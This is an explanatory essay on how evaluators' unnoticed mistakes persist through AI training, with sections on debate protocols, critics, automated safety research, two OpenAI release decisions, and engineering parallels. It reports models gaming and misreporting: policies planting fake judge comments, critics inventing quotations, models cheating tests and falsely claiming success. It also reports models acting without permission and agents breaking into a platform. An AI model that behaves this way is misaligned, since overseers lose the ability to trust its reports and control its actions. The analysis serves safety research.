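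Even a critic that can identify the correct verdict may struggle to persuade a judge of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on math solutions using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for persuading a weaker judge model of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

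### Judges who start out confident

An evaluator who is confident in a wrong answer has reason to discount a critique, and the reason is sound. Let *a* be the chance that the critic raises an objection she finds convincing when a proof is valid, and *b* the chance when it is flawed. After hearing a convincing objection, her odds that the proof is valid should be

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

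Suppose the critic is good, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8. If the evaluator was 95% sure of the proof, an objection should lower her odds from 19:1 to about 2.4:1, or 70%, and she should defer under Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of 0.2. If she was 99% sure, she should still be 93% sure and keep her label. With this critic, an objection should lead her to defer only if she started out less than 97% sure. The single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study won people over 51% of the time when wrong and 75% when right. An objection from that adviser should lower her confidence only from 95% to 93%.

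A counterexample such as *f*(*x*) = *x* settles the matter whatever the evaluator believed before, because she can check it herself. So critique works best on confident mistakes when the flaw is easy to verify, and worst when she has to weigh the critic's word against her own judgment.

Few experiments have split their results by how confident the judges were at first. Rahman and colleagues did so for people who watched two AIs debate.

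| Confidence before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 57% → 77% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% | 56% → 67% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 13.1% | 70% → 71% |

The accuracy before the debate can be calculated from the other figures. Accuracy rose a lot among people who were initially unsure but barely changed among those who were initially confident, because they corrected only slightly more wrong answers than they abandoned correct ones. Two-thirds of the confident mistakes remained after the debate. The low-confidence percentages are consistent with a group of only 30 sessions, so the size of that group's gain is uncertain.

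Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a weaker difference in the same direction. They ran five experiments with 507 people on topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, choosing claims so that about half of the participants would start with a false belief. Each person judged one claim before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but stayed about the same with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). People with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

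People's confidence after the debate was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A quarter of these high-confidence judgments were therefore wrong, and nothing would have flagged them as errors.

Carro and colleagues also instructed judge models to hold false beliefs. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to argue from a false belief is a poor substitute for a real misconception, and the models may only have been following the instruction.

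Neither study directly tests the blind spots that matter most in training, such as an expert's confident mistake about a proof. The participants were laypeople judging facts they could have looked up. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. used tasks closer to training but did not report results by the judge's initial confidence.

### Letting a debater overrule the evaluator

If critique can't reliably change a confident evaluator's mind, a debate could instead work around her errors. Hilton and Irving proposed a way to do this in 2025 for the UK AI Security Institute. They distinguish errors in known places (recognized gaps), which developers can hope to handle by other means, from errors in unknown places (blind spots). They assume only that the blind spots are small, not that anyone can locate them.

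Let *H*(*x*) be the human evaluator's answer to a question *x*, and let μ be some distribution of questions. The assumption is that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small number such as 0.001. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues against her, and both can put small questions to the evaluator. Hilton and Irving let Bob choose a set of questions on which he may replace the evaluator's answer with any answer he likes. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.

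Suppose Alice argues that a long proof is valid, and one step depends on the evaluator's mistaken belief that continuous functions on open intervals always have maxima. If questions about such maxima make up less than 0.1% of all questions, Bob, the opposing debater, can overrule the evaluator on every one of them, and Alice loses. If Alice has a case that holds whichever 0.1% of the evaluator's answers Bob rewrites, she wins. Hilton and Irving state that with computationally unlimited debaters, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions (0.1% in this example). The evaluator never learns where she was wrong, but the verdict doesn't depend on her mistake.

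A real Bob could not write out his whole set of questions, so Hilton and Irving would save a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question, they would ask a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the evaluator's answer, and they would check on a sample from μ that he doesn't reject too many answers. This requires Cliff to have thought through a lot in advance, and they aren't sure how to fix that.

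μ can describe either the ordinary questions that people receive or the questions that trained debaters ask, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose people are wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions, and half of these errors concern maxima on open intervals, a topic that makes up 0.05% of ordinary questions and that people always get wrong. A debater who wins by exploiting this misconception will steer toward it. If 60% of the questions in trained debates are about such maxima, people are wrong on at least 60% of debate questions, although their error rate on ordinary questions has not changed. If debaters ask no question more than *k* times as often as people ordinarily do, the error rate in debates is at most *k*ε. Here *k* is at least 1,200, so *k*ε is above 100% and the limit gives no protection.

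Bob's allowance therefore has to use the same distribution as the assumption about errors. If both use ordinary questions, Bob can overrule everything about these maxima, since 0.05% is within his 0.1% allowance. If his allowance counts questions in the debates but the error rate comes from ordinary ones, he can overrule only 0.1% of the debate questions, even though people are wrong on 60% of them. Developers can observe what the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution. If they measure errors on the debaters' questions, they have to show that people rarely err on questions that training selected for being persuasive, and the selection changes as training continues.

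Readers raised two objections to the proposal, one of which was that it is unclear how anybody could verify ε, since many of the questions have no source of correct answers to compare with the evaluator's. The replies suggested two methods. Bigger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers, which gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Developers could also raise ε until debates stop making progress, then lower it a little. The second method chooses ε for usefulness rather than safety, and the respondent conceded that it "isn't amazing". The first finds only errors that more effort corrects, so the estimate of ε leaves out any misconception the expert team shares with the evaluator.

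The other objection is that Bob may be too powerful. Suppose the evaluator could always tell whether a computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program that Alice can't analyze by herself. The evaluator's answers about that program and closely related ones are a tiny fraction of her answers about all programs. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the question, he can rewrite all of those answers within his allowance, so Alice can't win even when she is right. The same could happen to a true claim in any narrow field. Measuring ε on ordinary questions protects against rare misconceptions, but it can also block true conclusions that depend on rare knowledge.

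The theoretical debate protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) guarantees that whenever a claim is wrong, one debater can efficiently point the human judge to a flawed part of it. It also guarantees that honest and correct play is the best strategy on every question, whereas an earlier protocol guaranteed honesty on all but a small fraction of questions. But a judge who confidently misjudges the part the debater identifies will still reach the wrong verdict.

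### Critics with the same blind spots

A critic helps only with mistakes it doesn't share. Elasky and colleagues found that when their critics erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to correct ones. On the pairs where debate worked, the judge's score was within about 3 points of the critic's, so if the critic misses an error, the judge will tend to miss it too.

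A critic is more likely to share the judge's blind spots when both models come from one family. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter suggested that a critic from the judge's own family could be systematically blind to the same errors, and the researchers planned to test critics from other families. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured correlated errors among judge models, which gives good reason to expect such overlap even between models from different companies.

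Carro and colleagues found something similar among panels of judge models that discussed a debate before giving a verdict. When all three judges were the same model, a judge outnumbered two to one gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time and a wrong view only 17.7% of the time. When the judges were different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively, so discussion favored the correct view. This reversal was statistically significant only for panels of seven. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personality, so the choice of models may not fully explain the reversal.

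The earlier arithmetic shows how training suffers when the critic shares the evaluator's blind spot. Without a critic, the evaluator who accepted 10 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones trained a policy that was 67% accurate. If a critic leads her to reject four of the five wrong outputs, the policy ends up with 10 correct outputs for every wrong one, or 91% accuracy. If the critic shares most of her blind spot and exposes only one error, the ratio is 10 to 4, or 71%. If the better critic also leads her to reject three correct outputs, the ratio is 7 to 1, or 88%. A critic that objects too often therefore improves accuracy more than one that misses most of the same errors as the evaluator. In each case, the remaining errors are those that both the evaluator and the critic miss.

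### Policies trained against a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style math problems, with a smaller, weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the Flash model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against the solution before the judge decided. If the judge gave the solution a reward of *r*, the critic got 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

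In the baseline, the policy learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its verdicts became less accurate. The policy's accuracy fell while its reward rose.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6%, and a policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

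The critic was not honest, however. Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early on but rarely did by the end, when it had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training by debate will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

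They contrast their results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and co-workers, in which the policy became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A policy may therefore improve even when the judge's verdicts get worse, because a correct solution can still be harder to attack.

It is less clear that the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic did help, in experiments that imitate training by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. On programming problems with no critic, this selection raised the policy's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an untrained critic removed the effect, and also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. But their main results come from 28 questions,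 and selecting among samples can't reveal tricks that a policy would learn on one question and reuse on others.

Such tricks may be the main danger. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the policy's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this happened because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while the mathematics varies.

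Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before deciding. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the policy reply to the critic recovered much of the lost reliability, although the replies became more aggressive and relied on capital letters and accusations. The researchers could see all of this only because every problem had a correct answer that the training never used.

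## Why undetected errors go uncorrected

According to premise 4, nothing prompts anyone to correct a confident mistake. The first three premises cover what happens up to the end of a training run. Developers may still have months or years afterwards to find a wrong label, and they are much more likely to find it if it was flagged.

Suppose that a year after training on the 1,000 items, the developer hires a mathematician who can judge all of them. The evaluator flagged 200 items and guessed wrong on half of those, so the mathematician finds one mistake for every two flagged items he checks. The other 800 contain 95 wrong labels, so he finds one mistake for every 8.4 of those he checks. The developer also has less reason to pay for checking the 800, because the model trained on those labels does well on any test the evaluator marks. If the developer asks the evaluator to recheck her own work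 instead, she will probably fix most of her slips but confirm the 60 wrong labels that come from her misunderstanding.

### Mistakes that pass to the next judge

Developers also reuse labels. They may train a judge model on them and then have that judge label data for later models.

Suppose the developer has two candidate judges and keeps the one that agrees more often with the evaluator's 800 unflagged labels. One judge is always right. The other has learned the evaluator's false rule for the class of 100 items she misunderstands but is right about everything else. Neither reproduces her 35 slips.

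| Judge | Agrees with her on the 700 items she understands | Agrees with her on the 100 she misunderstands | Overall agreement | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 665 | 40 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Learned her false rule | 665 | 100 | 95.6% | 92.5% |

The developer keeps the worse judge. Breaking the results down by subject is even more misleading, because this judge agrees perfectly with the evaluator on the items they both get wrong. The same counts favored the human simulator over the direct translator, but here they determine which judge labels the next model's data. The evaluator's mistake would then persist even if she left the company.

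If the evaluator had flagged the 100 items, each judge would have agreed with her on 665 of the remaining 700. The judges would have been tied, and the developer would have known which items to use to break the tie.

A trained model may not inherit its evaluator's errors. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, strong students copied their teachers' errors heavily when those were easy to predict, but often ignored other errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents trained against the same reward model to inherit its systematic biases, but they argue for this without measuring it.

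### When trial and error fails

Engineers fix most products by releasing them, watching what goes wrong and repairing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that safety researchers should concentrate on situations where this loop fails. He reasoned that if trial and error is enough to make advanced AI safe, things will probably go well without those researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs.

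The loop could fail because a powerful system has to work the first time, but a more ordinary cause is that people can't fix problems they don't see. Wentworth therefore considers RLHF an unusually bad safety strategy. It trains away the problems that evaluators notice and leaves the rest, so the remaining problems are harder to see.

One of his examples is an AI system that designs a working fusion generator, which somebody could easily turn into a bomb. The people who asked for the design never think to ask about bombs. They could ask the AI which questions to ask, but they would still have to judge its answers, and acting on malicious advice even once might leave them unable to correct anything.

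A reader of the argument put the difficulty in terms of a deadline. Trial and error will eventually find a solution if there is one, but an irreversible catastrophe limits the number of attempts. If each round of testing and release exposes a particular problem with probability *q*, the chance of finding it within *N* rounds is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

With five rounds, developers have a 97% chance of finding a problem that shows up in half of rounds, but only a 23% chance of finding one that shows up in 5% of them. They would need 45 rounds to have a 90% chance of finding the rarer problem.

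The main objection is that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and if making AI safe is moderately difficult, the fixes could determine whether AI ends up safe. Finding particular failures early could also lead researchers to better methods.

A toy calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a model has 20 problems, each with a 30% chance of being found in any round, and developers fix every problem they find. Training on approval removes 15 of the problems at once, but each of the other five then has only a 5% chance of being found in any round.

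| Rounds of testing and repair | Problems left without approval training | Problems left with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Approval training is far better at first but worse from the fifth round on. This result depends on how well the training hides the errors it doesn't fix, and the little evidence available suggests that it hides them less well than the table assumes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the share of wrong programs that people caught fell from about 70% to 52%, a much smaller drop than the table's, which is from 30% to 5%.

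Wentworth replied that ordinary business would fix any problem people can easily notice, so extra research on RLHF matters only in a narrow range of cases between easy and hopeless. He thinks that range is negligible, and he puts the chance that iteration fails for human-level AI close to 1. His critic answered that the argument doesn't justify that much confidence. Premise 4 requires only that hidden problems last longer than visible ones, which the critic did not dispute.

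Another reader pointed out that societies already correct hidden failures reasonably well, because badly run companies lose customers and bad governments lose elections. Such correction works when the people harmed can tell what is hurting them and go elsewhere. It was slow for the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, which manufacturers sold for decades before chemists discovered the harm.

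### Research that seems to have succeeded

Bowkis and colleagues apply a similar argument to a plan for automating safety research, in which each generation of AI agents works out how to make the next one safe. The agents' work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, developers release the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

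Bowkis and colleagues focus on a failure that nobody recognizes, a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the possibility that the plan fails because the current agents are already scheming and sabotage the work. Developers can hold back the next agent if they know they have failed, but if they wrongly believe they have succeeded, they will release it and rely on its research.

The risk adds up over generations. If each assessment had a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed fatal error, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors all came from a single misconception, the chance would be closer to 5%, but all ten assessments would be wrong if it occurred.

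Human researchers make undetected errors too. Apart from the effect of training on approval, Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why errors in automated research would be harder to catch:

- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for, and a reviewer might not think to check file names.
- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow.
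- Agents can produce far more research than people can carefully review.
- Agents that share weights and training data make related mistakes, so ten of their papers are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

The last problem is that papers can share a false assumption, even when each is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that the next agent is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose they all assume the same theory of how agents behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is false. In that case the papers provide no evidence and the odds stay even, so the overall risk is about 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, a hundred times higher.

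Flawed measurements could spread in the same way. People now design most of the measures of safety that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own eventually, and a flaw in one of these would affect all later research that relies on it.

Bowkis and colleagues have solid evidence that models already make such errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the companies caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current ones are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has compared how many errors reviewers miss in automated and human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of papers and another team looks for them with an agent's help.

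They concede that science usually corrects its own errors, as it did with the aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through this medium. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Self-correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

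Bowkis and colleagues expect iteration to work badly for AI safety because researchers can't directly observe what they want to know. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark and adjusting, but they can't test its safety by releasing it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. They have to rely on indirect measures and judge what these imply. This is a good reason to distrust iteration when the first failure could be catastrophic, but many failures are not catastrophic, and developers can learn from those after release.

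### A release and a cancellation

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

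Before the release, the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. Management chose the good results over the testers' unease and released the update.

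The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an account published on May 2, the company described the launch as "the wrong call".

Some people had noticed something wrong, so the error was not completely undetected. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

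The good results were also weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavior problem. A test that doesn't measure the problem passes just as often with it as without it, so a pass leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of updates with the problem and 15% of those without it, their unease raises the chance to 31%. If the problem is flattery, and users like 80% of flattering updates and 50% of others, a successful user trial raises the chance further, to 42%. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so their approval in a trial was a poor check on it.

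The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's report, the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intentions. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

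OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as a delay and quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The people responsible for the release knew about the problem beforehand and could name it because they had tests for it.

The contrast fits premise 4. The problem that the tests measured kept a model from the public, while the one they didn't measure reached ChatGPT's users. But too much else changed in seventeen months for the comparison to prove much. In September 2026 OpenAI reported results from a new suite of alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model in the series. It had also tightened its alignment thresholds after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, so GPT-6.1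 might have passed under the old ones. OpenAI was also under more outside pressure. NPR notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

The GPT-4o case also partly counts against premise 4, because OpenAI corrected the error within days. But flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a model gave subtly wrong advice about a rare drug interaction, far fewer users could notice, and its ratings might stay high.

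A recognized problem gets repaired only if someone with authority decides to act. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The testers who doubted GPT-4o had no power to stop the launch.

Both cases are public because somebody found the problem. If a company has released a model with a flaw that its staff and users have all missed, nobody has reported it. The alignment tests that caught GPT-6.1's deception could also have missed other faults in the same model.

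## Undetected failures in safety engineering

Engineers who design protective equipment have long planned for faults that nobody notices, and they have calculated how much more risk these add than faults that set off an alarm. A valve that must close in an emergency may sit unused for years, and if it seizes during that time, the plant runs normally until an emergency comes and the valve fails to close.

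### Latent failures and Three Mile Island

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) separates the active failures that contribute to disasters from the latent ones. An active failure is an error with an immediate bad effect, usually made by someone at the controls, such as a pilot or a train driver. A latent failure, or latent error, is a decision or action that does no harm until it combines with something else, such as a technical fault or another person's mistake. Designers, managers and maintenance crews are the most likely sources of latent failures. Reason cites a nuclear industry analysis of 180 reported events, which found that operators initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes.

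The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, involved several undetected failures. At 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Workers had closed both valves for a routine test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

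During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the power to the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects on plant workers or the public.

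An operator found the closed emergency valves after eight minutes by checking the lights, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. The stuck relief valve went unnoticed about 18 times as long. The operators had a backup valve that would have stopped the leak, but nothing on the panel showed that they needed it. They explained away the high temperature in the pipe below the relief valve because that pipe usually ran hot.

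The operators took a light showing that the power was off as evidence that the valve was closed. The valve stuck that morning, but the light's design was a latent failure that could have misled them on any earlier day. Two faults in one accident can't establish a general rule, but the misleading light has a close parallel in AI training, where a developer takes a label showing that an evaluator approved an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

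The accident also shows how recognized faults can do harm. Water leaking into a control system probably stopped the first pumps, and the company had not fixed the leak even though it had occurred at least twice before. Once the accident began, about 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

Reason also explains why organizations leave latent failures in place. Managers get quick, clear feedback about production, but feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive until a major accident. Similarly, a developer watching a training run sees the reward update at every step but has no comparable measure of how much of it is undeserved.

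### What an undetected failure costs

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, compares detected and undetected failures numerically. Vatn (2022) explains how it classifies hardware failures in *TPK4120*, a university lecture summary. A dangerous failure leaves a device unable to do its job, while a safe failure doesn't, though it may shut the plant down for no reason. (In labeling, the nearest equivalents are a false positive and a false negative, respectively.) A dangerous failure counts as detected if the device's automatic self-test finds it and raises an alarm. Otherwise it stays hidden until a real emergency or a *proof test*, the engineers' periodic check that the device still works.

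The standard measures a rarely used device by its average unavailability, the share of time when it could not respond to an emergency. Let λ<sub>U</sub> be the rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ<sub>D</sub> the rate of detected ones, *T* the time between proof tests and *R* the repair time.

During one test interval, the device suffers an undetected failure with a probability of about λ<sub>U</sub>*T*. The failure is equally likely to begin at any moment in the interval, so on average it has lasted *T*/2 when the test reveals it. The expected time out of action is therefore λ<sub>U</sub>*T* × *T*/2 per interval, and dividing by *T* gives a share of λ<sub>U</sub>*T*/2. Detected failures occur about λ<sub>D</sub>*T* times per interval and last *R* each, which gives a share of λ<sub>D</sub>*R*. The total is

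$$U \approx \lambda_U\,\frac{T}{2} + \lambda_D\,R.$$

The approximation holds when failures are rare within one test interval. In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive a fuller version that also counts the repair time for each undetected failure, which makes little difference when tests are a year apart.

Suppose a device averages one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Its self-test detects 90% of these failures, engineers test it once a year (every 8,760 hours), and repairs take 8 hours.

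| | Detected failures | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours | 9 | 1 |
| Average time out of action | 8 hours | 4,380 hours |
| Share of time unavailable | 0.007% | 0.438% |
| Share of total unavailability | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The 10% of failures that go undetected cause about 98% of the device's unavailability. A device that broke ten times as often but always raised the alarm would be unavailable only 0.08% of the time, less than a fifth as much as this one. Halving the repair time would reduce total unavailability by less than 1%, while testing every month instead of every year would cut it by a factor of ten.

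Even the share from detected failures may overstate the danger. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* notes that known downtime counts only if the plant keeps running during the repair. If operators shut the plant down, they lose production but face no emergency without protection. Leaving flagged items out of training resembles a shutdown, but it protects less because the policy will still answer questions of the excluded kind.

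The formula also assumes that the annual test reveals every hidden failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", partly because pushing a live process to its limits can be dangerous. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the example of an emergency valve whose testers check that it closes in time but not whether it leaks when closed. In this example, internal leaks make up 15% of the valve's failures, so the test finds only 85%. The rest remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. In the association's calculation for a complete pressure-protection system, allowing for incomplete tests lowered the risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

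The effect on the single device is larger. Suppose the annual test finds 85% of the undetected failures and engineers replace the device every 20 years, so that the other 15% last ten years on average. The unavailability becomes

$$10^{-6}\,(0.85 \times 4{,}380 + 0.15 \times 87{,}600) + 0.00007 \approx 1.7\%,$$

nearly four times as high as before. Failures that neither the self-test nor the annual test can find are only 1.5% of all dangerous failures, but they now cause 78% of the unavailability.

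### Computers that stop and computers that give wrong answers

Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they run copies of a program on several machines so that the service survives failures. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) describes two kinds of failure. In a fail-stop failure, the machine halts and the others can tell that it has failed. In a Byzantine failure, the machine may do anything, including return a wrong answer that looks normal.

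A service needs *f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* fail-stop failures, because any answer that arrives is correct and one surviving machine is enough. It needs 2*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* that give wrong answers, because the correct answers must outvote the wrong ones. For two failures, that means three machines in the first case and five in the second.

The number of machines needed can be higher still if messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, as on the internet. The algorithm in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* needs 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* failures, or seven for two. The service can't wait for every machine, because *f* of them may never answer. But the silent machines may be correct and only slow, so *f* of the answers it receives may still be wrong. With seven machines, it can act on five answers, of which at least three are correct.

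The same counting applies to annotators. If annotators always abstained on items they couldn't judge, three would be enough to tolerate two who couldn't judge an item, since any verdict would be sound. If those two might be confidently wrong, the developer would need five. This count assumes that no more than two are wrong, and Schneider relies on keeping machines physically and electrically separate to make their failures independent. Annotators who learned from the same guidelines have no such separation, and judge models often make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

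Engineers therefore try to design machines that stop instead of returning wrong answers. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* discusses how to approximate a processor that halts before other machines can see an erroneous change. Engineers can only approximate such a processor because ordinary ones sometimes return wrong results without any sign of trouble.

*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without a log entry, exception or error report. Its causes include manufacturing defects and design bugs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and Alibaba have reported it in large data centers, and that Amazon and others have studied its effects on the training of language models.

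*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that defective chips escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. It calls for ways to find defective chips after installation and to diagnose them from how the whole system misbehaves.

Some checks can catch a wrong result without repeating the computation. Suppose a processor has to compute 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. Adding the multipliers of 5 and the multipliers of 6 first gives (1+3)×5 + (2+4)×6 = 56, which should equal the sum of the two results. If a faulty processor returns 17 and 38, their sum is 55, and the mismatch reveals an error. Programmers use checksums like this to protect the large matrix multiplications that make up much of the computation in training a model.

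A few kinds of labeling allow something similar. An evaluator who can't follow how someone solved an equation can still check the answer by substituting it back in, and a program can check a mathematical proof if its author writes it in a formal language. The program finds gaps that a reader would miss, although someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

### Programs that failed together

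In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed protecting software by having several teams write the same program independently and using the answer most versions gave. This approach depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simplified missile-defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

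Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already handled several million. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at about 127 if the programs had failed independently.

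One shared mistake came from a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

Most of the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had estimated, but the students didn't know where the mistakes were, like the annotator who knows that 5% of her labels are wrong but can't say which. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

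About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, among other explanations, that compilers and ordinary tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common human misconceptions. If so, testing had concentrated the remaining errors where the tests didn't look, much as training concentrates a model's errors in its evaluator's blind spot.

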